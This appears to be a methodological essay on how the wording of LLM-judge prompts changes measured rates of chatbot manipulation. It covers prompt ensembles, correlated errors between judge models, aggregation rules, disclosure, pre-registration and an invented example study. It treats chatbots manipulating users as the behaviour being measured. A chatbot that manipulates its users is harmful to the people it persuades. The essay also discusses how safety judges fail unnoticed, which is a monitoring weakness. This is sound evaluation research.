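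Flips on messages that seem clear are worth reviewing too. In the safety-policy experiment by Weng and colleagues, equivalent rewrites of the policy also changed verdicts on cases where people agreed. Those flips are more likely to reflect a problem with the judge than with the definition.

The final check of a revised prompt should be done on messages that were not used to revise it. Törnberg (2024) likewise argues, in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, that researchers measuring accuracy must not use validation data to improve a prompt, because the reported performance would then be too high.

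### Stable scores that are wrong

A judge that labels every message harmless would have perfect raw agreement across wordings. Liu's PolitiFact results are a less extreme example. The models chose the correct grade only about 30% of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied between prompts, which Liu calls "stubborn consistency". With partial credit, Llama's average score was 0.71. The sample had 200 statements for each of the six grades, so if the grades are evenly spaced, a model that always answered with one of the two middle grades would score 0.70.

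*The signal is the ceiling* shows that scores can be stable across prompts and models, but that this stability guarantees little. Researchers at Dimension Labs, a language-data company, had models read comments from 9,961 baseball fans and predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the game-day experience. They used a basic prompt with GPT-4.1 and a customised one with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2. For 93.5% of the fans, the four predictions differed by no more than one point.

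That figure mixes changes of prompt with changes of model. With the model held fixed at GPT-4.1, the two prompts gave identical predictions for 79% of fans and predictions within one point for 99.8%. This agreement is impressive because the customised prompt added a three-step decision process, including an instruction not to penalise minor complaints too heavily.

The researchers attribute the stability to the clarity of the comments. When a text clearly supports one rating, they argue, the choice of prompt and model matters little. This is consistent with small changes in probability flipping only close decisions. Their breakdown by type of text supports the explanation only indirectly, because it measures accuracy, not stability. With the best configuration, 86% of predictions were within one point of the fan's rating when the comment contained only positive keywords, compared with 44%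 when it contained only negative ones. Subtle manipulation is probably closer to the second group, so a manipulation judge may be less stable than these results suggest.

Only 61% to 69% of predictions were within one point of the fan's own rating, depending on the configuration. Most of the large errors were underestimates. One fan joked about the long queues and the strain in their neck, then gave the day a 10, but the model predicted 3. All four configurations tended to predict ratings that were too low, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem.

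One-point differences in score can still matter if the researcher applies a cut-off. The total variation distance between two prompts' scores is the upper limit on how far the flag rate can move at any cut-off. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share of texts at each score. For the two GPT-4.1 prompts it was 0.045, so the flag rate could not have changed by more than 4.5 percentage points. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with the customised prompt, the limit was about 24 percentage points.

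### Unstable scores with other causes

A low score may mean that the paraphrases drifted in meaning, especially if a model wrote them, rather than that the judge is sensitive to phrasing. Barrie and colleagues suggest looking at when agreement drops. The judge is probably sensitive if agreement drops while the paraphrases are still close to the original, but bad instructions are the likely cause if it drops only once they become garbled. Barrie and colleagues also point out that automatic paraphrasing makes it harder for researchers to select only favourable wordings. Their package lets users edit bad paraphrases, and they recommend publishing the edited list.

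Software cannot settle whether two prompts mean the same thing, so people have to check. This takes little work because the number of comparisons depends on the number of prompts, not the number of messages. The 880 items in *JudgeSense* use only 40 pairs of instructions, and a team with ten paraphrases needs ten comparisons with the original. The people checking should look for changes in strictness as well as topic.

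Malformed answers can also look like instability. In the survey on the most important issue, GPT-3.5 was asked to reply with a number for each category but often replied with something else. When Barrie and colleagues removed those replies, agreement rose sharply across repeated runs and paraphrases. Removing malformed replies barely raised agreement for the voter profiles with six characteristics, which suggests that the labels themselves were unstable there.

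Filtering out refusals and unreadable replies can bias the results if the missing answers are not random. On the relevance task in *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet refused about 25% of requests and gave unreadable replies to another 22%. A manipulation judge might refuse mostly when messages are abusive or threatening, and dropping those messages would make the flag rate too low. Studies should therefore report the share of missing answers alongside the agreement figures.

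The usual benchmark of 0.8 for alpha is a convention from human coding, and Barrie and colleagues use it as a rough guide rather than a pass mark. The flag rate can change a lot even when alpha is above 0.8. Suppose prompt A flags 20 of 100 messages and prompt B flags the same 20 plus seven more. Alpha is 0.81, but the flag rate rises from 20% to 27%. A judge with that score is not stable enough for a study looking for a difference of three percentage points between two chatbots if each chatbot's messages were judged with a different prompt.

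*JudgeSense* also requires self-agreement of at least 90%, because a noisy judge can look robust to rewording. The researchers chose this minimum after a pilot in which a wrong setting reduced self-agreement to 86% and hid the entire effect. They acknowledge that the minimum is a judgment call and also report the results without it. Without the minimum, the average loss of agreement is 2.3 points smaller on coherence and unchanged on factuality.

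## Combining the labels from several prompts

When paraphrases of a prompt produce different labels, a team rarely has a good reason to prefer one paraphrase. It can run several on the same messages and use a rule to combine each message's labels into a single result, an approach known as a prompt ensemble. The result then depends less on the wording of any one prompt. But the choice of rule can change the flag rate, and combining prompts does not remove errors they all share.

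### Majority, average or any

Suppose a language-model judge labels 100 messages using each of ten paraphrases of a prompt. It flags 10 messages under all ten paraphrases, another 30 under four of them, and the other 60 under none.

| Messages | Prompts that flag them | Counted by majority | Counted by average | Counted by "any" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 4 of 10 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
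| 60 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag rate | | 10% | 22% | 40% |

A majority vote flags a message if more than half of the prompts do, and the "any" rule flags it if at least one does. The average counts each message as the fraction of prompts that flag it, so if four of ten prompts flag each of 30 messages, those messages add 30 × 0.4 = 12 to the total.

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a threshold, like choosing a cut-off on a rating scale. The average has no cut-off and equals the mean of the ten prompts' separate flag rates, which is also the rate a team would expect from picking one of the ten prompts at random.

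The majority rate can change abruptly. If a model update raised the 30 disputed messages from four votes to six, the majority rate would jump from 10% to 40%, while the average would rise only from 22% to 28%. The "any" rate would stay at 40%, but it tends to grow as a team adds prompts, because each prompt can add false positives. Each of the eight cue checks in the DeepMind study can do the same. The "any" rule suits finding messages for people to check, but not estimating how common manipulation is.

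Some teams use different rules for different labels because they consider one kind of error worse. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), three judges gave colour labels to statements in legal answers, with red for incorrect ones. A statement was labelled red if any judge chose red, and otherwise it got the majority label. This scored highest of the four methods tested, at 0.852, for a customer that particularly wanted to catch incorrect statements.

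Subasic and colleagues compared rules for combining the scores from five paraphrases of a prompt by how well the results correlated with human scores on three datasets. Taking the most common score gave correlations of 0.44 to 0.47, and averaging gave 0.54 to 0.55. Accepting a score only if more than half of the prompts produced it gave 0.55 to 0.63.

That last rule seems best, but it gives no score when the prompts disagree too much, which happened for 41% of items on tasks with rating scales. When the researchers filled in the missing scores with the average, the correlation was higher than with plain averaging on one dataset and lower on two.

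### Errors that all the prompts share

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the prompts make different mistakes. If every prompt has the same error variance, the variance of an average over several prompts is:

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Here k is the number of prompts and σ² is the variance of one prompt's error. The correlation ρ measures how closely the errors of two prompts move together, from 0 if unrelated to 1 if identical. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for panels of judge models.

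The formula splits each prompt's error into a part shared by all the prompts, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that prompt, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over k prompts divides only the second variance by k. The table shows the typical error that remains after averaging if one prompt's flag rate is typically off by 5 percentage points.

| Prompts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
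| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

If the correlation between the prompts' errors is 0.4, adding four prompts to the first reduces the error by 1.4 points, and adding five more reduces it by only about another 0.2. The errors could easily be more correlated when the prompts are paraphrases given to a single judge model, because the same model reads the same message each time.

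Suppose the true rate of manipulation is 10%, but the judge mistakes some honest emotional appeals for manipulation under every wording. Five prompts give flag rates of 12%, 13%, 14%, 15% and 16%. Their average is 14%, and adding more paraphrases would keep it near 14% because they would share the same error. The narrow spread would also make the estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the usual checks can miss such an error. Kishore simulated three models, with four prompts each, rating how appropriate 120 written requests by learners of English were. The model ratings were given a bias towards longer requests that the simulated human raters did not share. The combined model ratings had a reliability of 0.93 and met every usual benchmark for agreement with the human raters. The bias appeared only when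 Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human ratings grew with the length of the request.

### Ten prompts voting on question types

In Liu's experiment on sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, majority voting seemed to remove most of the effect of wording. Liu compared votes by groups of one, three, five and ten prompts. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement rose from 0.71 between single prompts to nearly 0.9 between groups of five and 0.95 between groups of ten. Using groups of ten instead of single prompts cut the standard deviation of agreement by about 90% and raised accuracy by about 9%.

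The gain in agreement is probably overstated, because all the groups came from the same 20 prompts. Liu does not say how the groups were drawn, but some groups of ten must have shared prompts. Liu reports a standard deviation for their agreement, which requires at least two agreement figures, and 20 prompts make only two separate groups of ten, which give one figure.

Two groups of ten drawn at random from 20 prompts share five on average. If each prompt labelled a message manipulative or harmless by tossing a coin, the majority votes of two groups with no prompts in common would agree half the time. Sharing five prompts would raise agreement to about 65%, with ties broken at random. If both groups contained all 20 prompts, they would always agree, however arbitrary the labels were.

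Overlap also shrinks the spread, so the 90% figure does not measure how much two teams would differ if each wrote its own ten prompts. A fairer test would repeatedly split the prompts into two halves and compare their votes. It would also use prompts written by several people, since one researcher wrote all of Liu's.

The 9% gain in average accuracy is more credible because overlap between the votes doesn't inflate it. GPT-4o mini averaged 72% accuracy with single prompts, so the gain would bring it to about 78% if the figure is relative, or 81% if it means percentage points. The best single prompt also reached 81%, so voting did not clearly beat it. But a team without human labels can't tell which prompt is best, and voting at least avoids relying on one of the worst.

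Liu also warns that voting can reinforce a wrong answer that most prompts share. The size of the gain may not carry over to labeling manipulation, because classifying question types is a very different task with clear correct answers.

### Paraphrases together, definitions apart

A team can combine the labels from prompts that paraphrase one definition, because the differences between those labels are errors that averaging can reduce. Differences caused by rival definitions are not errors of this kind. Kishore calls a rewording that changes the concept "a different instrument, not a different prompt". The statistical method in Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also requires all the prompts in a pool to measure the same concept.

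Pooling definitions is still reasonable in some respects. A figure based on only one definition hides researchers' disagreement about what manipulation is. Psychologists often combine imperfect questions about anxiety or intelligence into one score because they assume the questions all reflect a common trait. Different definitions of manipulation might also reflect one concept that none of them fully captures. And since some rewordings are hard to classify as paraphrases or definition changes, a strict separation between the two may be partly arbitrary.

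Combining different criteria can work when there is a target for the combined score to predict. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten judges that each scored chatbot answers on a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. A small trained model that combined the scores explained 58% of the variation in overall ratings, compared with 50% for a scaled average and 35% for the best single judge. However, the overall ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, not from people.

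A flag rate for manipulation has no such target, so the average depends on the mix of definitions. In the earlier example, a broad definition gives 30% and a narrow one gives 4%. Three broad definitions and one narrow one would average 23.5%, while one broad and three narrow ones would average 10.5%.

Reporting a separate rate for each definition avoids this problem and still shows the disagreement. A team can pool the paraphrases of each definition to get its rate, then add the share of messages that count as manipulative under every definition. That share does not depend on how many near-duplicates of each definition the team included. The team could also report an overall average if it fixed the weights in advance and could justify them.

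### More prompts or more judge models

Adding another judge model can expose errors that one model makes under every paraphrase of the prompt. In Messing's study, three judge models rated 141 chatbot responses for safety. The unsafe label was rare, at about 6%, as manipulation is in many datasets. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated rate, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%.

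Wording effects shared by all the judges accounted for less than 0.5%, while effects that differed between judges accounted for 12.4%. A prompt that raises one judge's rate may lower another's, so some of its effect cancels out across a panel, but not for a team with only one judge.

Using three prompts with each of three judges would cut the standard error by a projected 49%, at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeated runs would cost 120 times as much as one prompt and one judge, and would reduce the error by only a further 5%.

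Kishore's simulation shows the same trade-off for individual ratings. The last column is more relevant to flag rates because it counts shifts that raise or lower every score.

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per text | Reliability for ranking texts | Reliability of score levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
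| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

These figures illustrate how to plan a study but are not evidence that models matter more than prompts, because Kishore chose how much variation each source would contribute before generating the data.

Contrary to Messing, Subasic and colleagues found that combining prompts improved reliability more than combining models did. But one model given five prompts can reliably make the same mistake on all of them. The researchers also did not compare the ensemble with repeated runs of one prompt, so they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from asking several times rather than from varying the wording.

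Different models share many errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences were logically related, using items that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

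At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt for the whole panel left the effective number of independent votes almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. The panel's majority vote barely beat the best single judge on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and lost to it on two others.

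More capable judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Combining six frontier models with five small open ones raised this to 3.8. That panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

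The same study gave five open models two styles of prompt, one asking the model to choose an answer directly and the other asking it to score both answers first. On one dataset, a single model's errors under the two prompts were less correlated than the errors of different models, and on another they were more correlated. A new prompt is therefore not always more redundant than a new model, though these two styles differ more than paraphrases usually do.

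### Learned weights

A simple vote treats every judge as equally reliable. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without human labels, and gives more weight to judges that seem reliable. But it assumes that judges err independently for a given true label. If several judges share a mistake, their agreement makes them look accurate, and the method may give them too much weight.

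Newer methods try to discount agreement that comes from shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models which judges tend to vote together and how this differs between toxic and harmless comments. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality that judges are meant to detect from influences, such as length, that affect many judges at once. Both papers tested their methods on toxicity in online comments.

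| Rule | Accuracy, Balasubramanian and colleagues | Accuracy, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69% | 69.1% |
| Learned weights, assuming independent errors | 72% | 73.5% |
| Learned weights, allowing for shared errors | 79% | 77.8% |

These are substantial gains on a label fairly close to manipulation, but they may not hold elsewhere. The version of *CARE* that did best on toxicity scored 54.3% on a set of human preferences between answers, lower than the 62.6% for a majority vote, while another version scored 69.5%. A team would need some human labels to know which version to trust. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

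Learned weights probably help less when the prompts are paraphrases of one another. *AGORA* (2026), another weighting method, improves on the plain average most when judges differ widely in reliability. Subasic and colleagues found that their original prompt and the best paraphrase differed by at most 0.02 in correlation with human scores, and that the best paraphrase varied between datasets. Equal weights are a sensible default when prompts differ this little. A weighting method that learns only from the judges' labels cannot detect a bias that all the judges share.

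### Keeping the cost down

Ten prompts cost about ten times as much as one, but a team can often skip some of the calls. In a majority vote of five, the last two calls are unnecessary if the first three labels match.

Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first label would match the consensus, so that further prompts could be skipped. They report that this reduced the average number of calls per item from five to about two and recovered 86% of the full ensemble's decisions. However, they calculated that average as if the first label always matched the consensus. On rating scales it matches for only 44% of items, and accounting for this raises the average to about three calls.

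The paper suggests skipping the ensemble on yes-or-no tasks, where the original prompt already matched the consensus 94.7% of the time. That advice is risky for a rare label, because if the other 5.3% of labels all changed in the same direction, a flag rate of 8.8% could fall to 3.5% or rise to 14.1%.

Repeating one prompt is simpler than using several, but it reduces only random variation between runs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes requesting eight answers in a single call and averaging the scores. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds diminishing returns from repeats and suggests starting with three to five.

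Rotating the prompts may be the cheapest way to estimate a flag rate. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates judge models across test items instead of choosing one at random each time, which cut the variance of benchmark scores by about 27% to 40% at the same cost. A team could similarly divide 6,000 messages at random among ten paraphrases of a prompt, 600 for each. The combined flag rate would estimate the ten-prompt average with one call per message, though with slightly more sampling error than running every prompt on every message. Each chatbot or experimental condition would need the same mix of prompts, or differences in wording could look like differences in manipulation. Because each message is labeled under only one wording, rotation cannot produce a majority vote and is a poor choice for a study that links individual labels to whether people changed their minds.

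## What a study should report

If a persuasion study publishes one flag rate from one judge prompt, readers can't tell how much the rate depends on the wording. To judge that, they need the prompt, the alternatives the team tried and the results under each.

### Current practice

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as annotators for social science or gave advice on using them. They found that 85 papers recommended using the models this way, at least under some conditions, and that 48 of those 85 (56.5%) disregarded validation.

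"Disregarded validation" probably means that the 48 papers did not tell readers to check a model's labels on their own data. At least 32 of the 48 must have tested models on real datasets, because 77 of the 93 papers did. The figure is therefore not the share of applied studies that skip validation.

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers in eight leading journals and found 27 applied studies that had prompted a model to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. These studies reported no validation for eight tasks and compared the model with human data in 30. In 29 tasks, they named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed criteria for what to include and exclude.

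Only four of the 27 papers explained how they turned the model's reply into a label. One team discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another kept asking the model until it gave a number.

The DeepMind manipulation study is stronger on validation than most of these papers, but it describes its judge incompletely. Akbulut and colleagues print the definitions of all eight cues and report how the judge performed against human labels. Their appendices reproduce the petitions, the information cards and the instructions for simulated participants word for word. But they do not print the judge's prompt or name the judge model. They mention an earlier version of the judge but not its flag rate, so readers cannot tell how much the revision changed the results.

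Other recent studies of manipulation or deception, including *DecepEval*, *Unknown Unknowns* and one by Eshuijs and colleagues, do name their judge models. None of the four appears to report flag rates for several paraphrases of the same definition.

### Choosing among plausible measures

Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *The Measurement Revolution?* why this missing information matters more than it used to. Researchers once struggled to find any measure they could apply to a large collection of texts. Now a team can easily produce many measures of the same concept, and these may support different conclusions. They compare this with the 1990s, when cheap computing let researchers run huge numbers of regressions and pick among the results. A researcher who keeps adjusting the judge's prompt until the result looks right is also picking among results, but at the measurement stage, perhaps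 without noticing.

Dell and Rambachan reject defining manipulation as whatever a particular model flags under a particular prompt, because two teams with different prompts would then be studying different concepts, and every new model would change the concept again.

They also reject agreement between several prompts or models as a sufficient defence, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is especially common when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

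One proposal is to write down an explicit definition of manipulation, including how to treat borderline cases, and test the judge against it. Human labels can then show how accurately the judge applies the definition, but not whether the definition is the right one.

The approach has trouble with messages that people label differently even when given the same written criterion. Dell and Rambachan treat such disagreement as a sign that the definition or the procedure may need refining. That is often right, but some disagreement about manipulation will probably remain after any refinement, because people differ on when emotional pressure bypasses someone's judgment. A team can then write the competing readings as separate definitions and report a result for each.

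### What to disclose

Each item in this table helps readers detect a particular error.

| What to report | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the definition | A definition broader or narrower than the paper's claims suggest |
| Exact model version and labelling dates | A model update partway through the study |
| Temperature, reasoning setting and number of runs | Random variation that looks like a difference between chatbots |
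| Worked examples | Mostly "yes" examples that lower the decision threshold |
| Order of questions and labels, and messages per prompt | Verdicts that depend on position or on neighbouring messages |
| Rating scale and cut-off | A cut-off that produces an unusually high or low flag rate |
| Treatment of refusals and unreadable replies | Missing labels concentrated among abusive messages |
| Number of prompts tried, and on which messages | A search for a favourable result |
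| Rule for choosing or combining prompts | A choice made after seeing the results |
| Flag rate and main finding under each prompt | A finding that depends on one wording |

General checklists already cover several of these items. GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel and colleagues published in 2026, has 14 core items for behavioural research. The copy of this checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) lists evaluating model output among the uses that authors should describe.

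Answers in a completed checklist can still be too imprecise. The GUIDE-LLM item on model identity requires an exact version and an access date, and warns against generic labels such as "GPT-4". Under that item, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) gives "gpt-4o" without a dated version or access date. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) is more useful here because it gives model identifiers and access dates, and warns that the model behind a provider's name may change.

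Providers also retire models, so another team may be unable to rerun the judge. Dell and Rambachan therefore ask whether the replication files include the model's original outputs. Outsiders can use these to recalculate the flag rate, try another cut-off and look for mistakes in the analysis. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, corrected their results on cues and persuasion after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

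If labelling lasts long enough for the model to change, the team also needs to check for drift. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends labelling a fixed set of texts before and after each version change and reporting both results.

Researchers disagree about how much of the prompt search a study should report. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect researchers to report every prompt they tried. It recommends reporting how the team reached the final prompt, what they changed and how the changes affected the output, but acknowledges that none of this prevents prompt-hacking. Baumann and colleagues want researchers to report every combination of model and prompt they tested.

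The stricter rule is practical for manipulation studies if it is limited to prompts that the team ran on the study's own messages, because a script can save those prompts and their results automatically. For early drafts tested only on pilot messages, a count and a short description should be enough, because the team could not have used the main result to choose among them.

### Registering prompts in advance

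Disclosure after a study depends on the team's honesty. Baumann and colleagues warn that once a study is finished, a deliberately chosen configuration is almost impossible to tell from a legitimate one. In 98.1% of cases in their data, at least one combination of model and prompt hid a real difference, and in 68.3% at least one reversed its direction. They therefore recommend pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before they begin.

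The plan for a manipulation judge should contain the definitions, all the paraphrases, the model version, the settings and the cut-off. It should also state the main comparison, how the team will combine the paraphrases, and what would justify excluding one. The plan should name a replacement model in case the provider withdraws the original before the study ends.

Registering a prompt is a weaker safeguard when the messages already exist, because a team could privately label them under 20 prompts, pick one and then register it. A team running a persuasion experiment can avoid this problem by registering its prompts before it recruits participants, since the conversations it will label haven't happened yet.

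A registered prompt can still turn out to be bad. If the judge misreads a question or returns unusable answers, the team should fix the prompt, explain the change and report the results of both versions. Readers can then use the registered plan to see which decisions came later.

### The two-design audit

Reiter and colleagues propose a minimum check for any study that reports how common a label is. The study's team labels the same texts with the same model under at least two reasonable task designs. The designs should differ in ways that could move the decision threshold, such as whether the judge sees messages one at a time or in groups. A team considering several models should repeat the check with each one.

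Testing two designs can reveal a problem but can't show how large it is. Suppose flag rates across reasonable designs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, the figure Reiter and colleagues found for offensive language. Two randomly chosen designs would then differ by less than two points about one time in five, so a small gap between them is weak evidence that the rate is stable. For studies that depend on an absolute rate, Reiter and colleagues recommend testing more designs and reporting the distribution or range.

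Their experiment also leaves out much of what a manipulation study would vary. They kept the wording constant, did not test worked examples or reasoning instructions, and collected all the labels in one period. A team that follows their audit exactly could miss a large effect of paraphrasing. A better minimum for a manipulation judge would be two paraphrases under each of two layouts, or four sets of labels.

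### A plot and a range

When a study tests more than a few prompts, a plot is easier to read than a list. Reiter and colleagues plot the flag rate for every combination of model and design, with the three repeated runs grouped. Readers can quickly see that the rates are nearly the same across repeated runs but vary more between designs.

A manipulation study could plot its main finding under each judge prompt. If the finding is a difference between two chatbots, each point would show that difference under one prompt, with a bar for its sampling interval. Sorting the points by size shows whether the difference changes sign under any prompt. Giving each definition its own panel keeps readers from mistaking a change of concept for an effect of wording. The plot should include every prompt in the registered plan and mark any that the team added later.

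The text can give the range of results across prompts beside the sampling interval. The interval shows how much the result might change with another sample of messages, and the range shows how much it changed with other wordings. In the Reiter experiment, for example, one model's margin of error on the offensive-language rate was 1.5 points from sampling alone but 11.1 points once it included repeated runs and task design.

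### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph and table come from an invented study that compares two chatbots. Its broad definition of manipulation covers any message that bypasses the reader's judgment, even if the message is true. The narrow definition also requires a falsehood.

> The judge labelled 2,000 messages from each chatbot, one per conversation, under two definitions with four paraphrases each. The team tested five draft prompts on 200 pilot messages, then registered all eight final prompts before collecting these messages. Under the broad definition, the average flag rate was 15.0% for chatbot A and 21.0% for chatbot B, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% sampling interval 3.9 to 8.1; range across paraphrases 5.3 to 7.4). Under the narrow definition, the rates were 3.2% and 3.6%, a difference of 0.4 points (interval −0.6 to 1.4; range −0.2 to 0.9). The judge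 flagged chatbot B more often under every paraphrase of the broad definition, but there was no clear difference under the narrow one. These rates are not corrected for the judge's errors; the appendix gives its recall and false-positive rate for each chatbot and definition.

| Paraphrase | Broad: A | Broad: B | Broad: difference (points) | Narrow: A | Narrow: B | Narrow: difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
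| 1 | 14.2% | 20.1% | 5.9 ± 2.3 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.5 ± 1.1 |
| 2 | 12.6% | 18.0% | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 2.7% | 2.5% | −0.2 ± 1.0 |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.3% | 7.4 ± 2.5 | 3.9% | 4.8% | 0.9 ± 1.3 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 20.6% | 5.3 ± 2.4 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 0.4 ± 1.1 |
| Average | 15.0% | 21.0% | 6.0 ± 2.1 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 0.4 ± 1.0 |

With only one prompt, the team could have reported anything from a clear difference of 7.4 points to no difference. The full table shows that most of this variation comes from the definition. It also shows that the difference between the chatbots is more stable than their flag rates. Under the broad definition, chatbot A's rate varies by 5.3 points, but the difference varies by only 2.1 because paraphrase 3 raises both rates.

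The range does not set limits on the true rate of manipulation. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that labels alone, from any number of prompts, are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%. This is because, if the labels had nothing to do with whether a message was manipulative, the same labels could appear whatever the true rate was.

Human labels narrow the possibilities. Suppose they show that, averaged over the four paraphrases, the judge flags at least a share *a* of manipulative messages and clears at least a share *b* of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues derive these limits:

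(average flag rate + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ average flag rate / a

For chatbot A under the broad definition, with *a* at 80% and *b* at 93%, the true rate lies between 8.6% and 18.8%, before allowing for sampling error. The four paraphrases gave rates from 12.6% to 17.9%, so the true rate could be lower than all of them.

### Cherry-picking, poor prompts and cost

If a study publishes a range, someone who wants chatbot B to look dangerous will cite 25.3%, and its developer will cite 2.5%. But a team that published only one figure could have made the same selection privately. A registered main estimate makes selective quotation easier to spot, because readers can compare the quoted number with the one the team had committed to.

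Ranges can make a judge look less stable when a team tests more paraphrases, because a larger set is more likely to include an extreme one. If the paraphrases' effects follow a normal distribution, going from four to eight widens the expected range by nearly 40%, even though the judge is no less stable. Studies should therefore report the number of prompts and the standard deviation alongside the range, since the standard deviation does not grow in this way.

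Poor paraphrases can also widen a range, whether they are written carelessly or meant to make a result look fragile. Baumann and colleagues count only plausible configurations and exclude prompts that are clearly unreasonable or produce nonsense. Similarly, human readers can check each paraphrase for a change in meaning before anyone sees its labels.

The timing of an exclusion matters because dropping even one prompt can change the results substantially. In the invented study, dropping paraphrase 3 would cut the range of chatbot A's broad flag rate from 5.3 points to 2.7. There may be a good reason to drop it, such as a verb that lowers the standard for manipulation, but a high flag rate is not one. The appendix should show the excluded prompts and their results so that readers can judge whether the exclusions were justified.

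Cost is a weaker objection for studies with human participants. The invented study needs 32,000 labels instead of 4,000, but the extra 28,000 would cost less than $2 at the average price Barrie and colleagues paid for an older model's labels. By comparison, the promised $3 bonuses for the 1,362 US participants in the DeepMind study's policy experiments alone come to about $4,100.

A judge that reasons at length costs more to run, and human work costs even more, because people have to write and check the paraphrases and label messages again for each extra definition. A small team can save money by running the main prompt on all the messages and the alternative prompts on a random sample of several hundred. Its estimate of the effect of wording would be rougher, but still more informative than a single flag rate.
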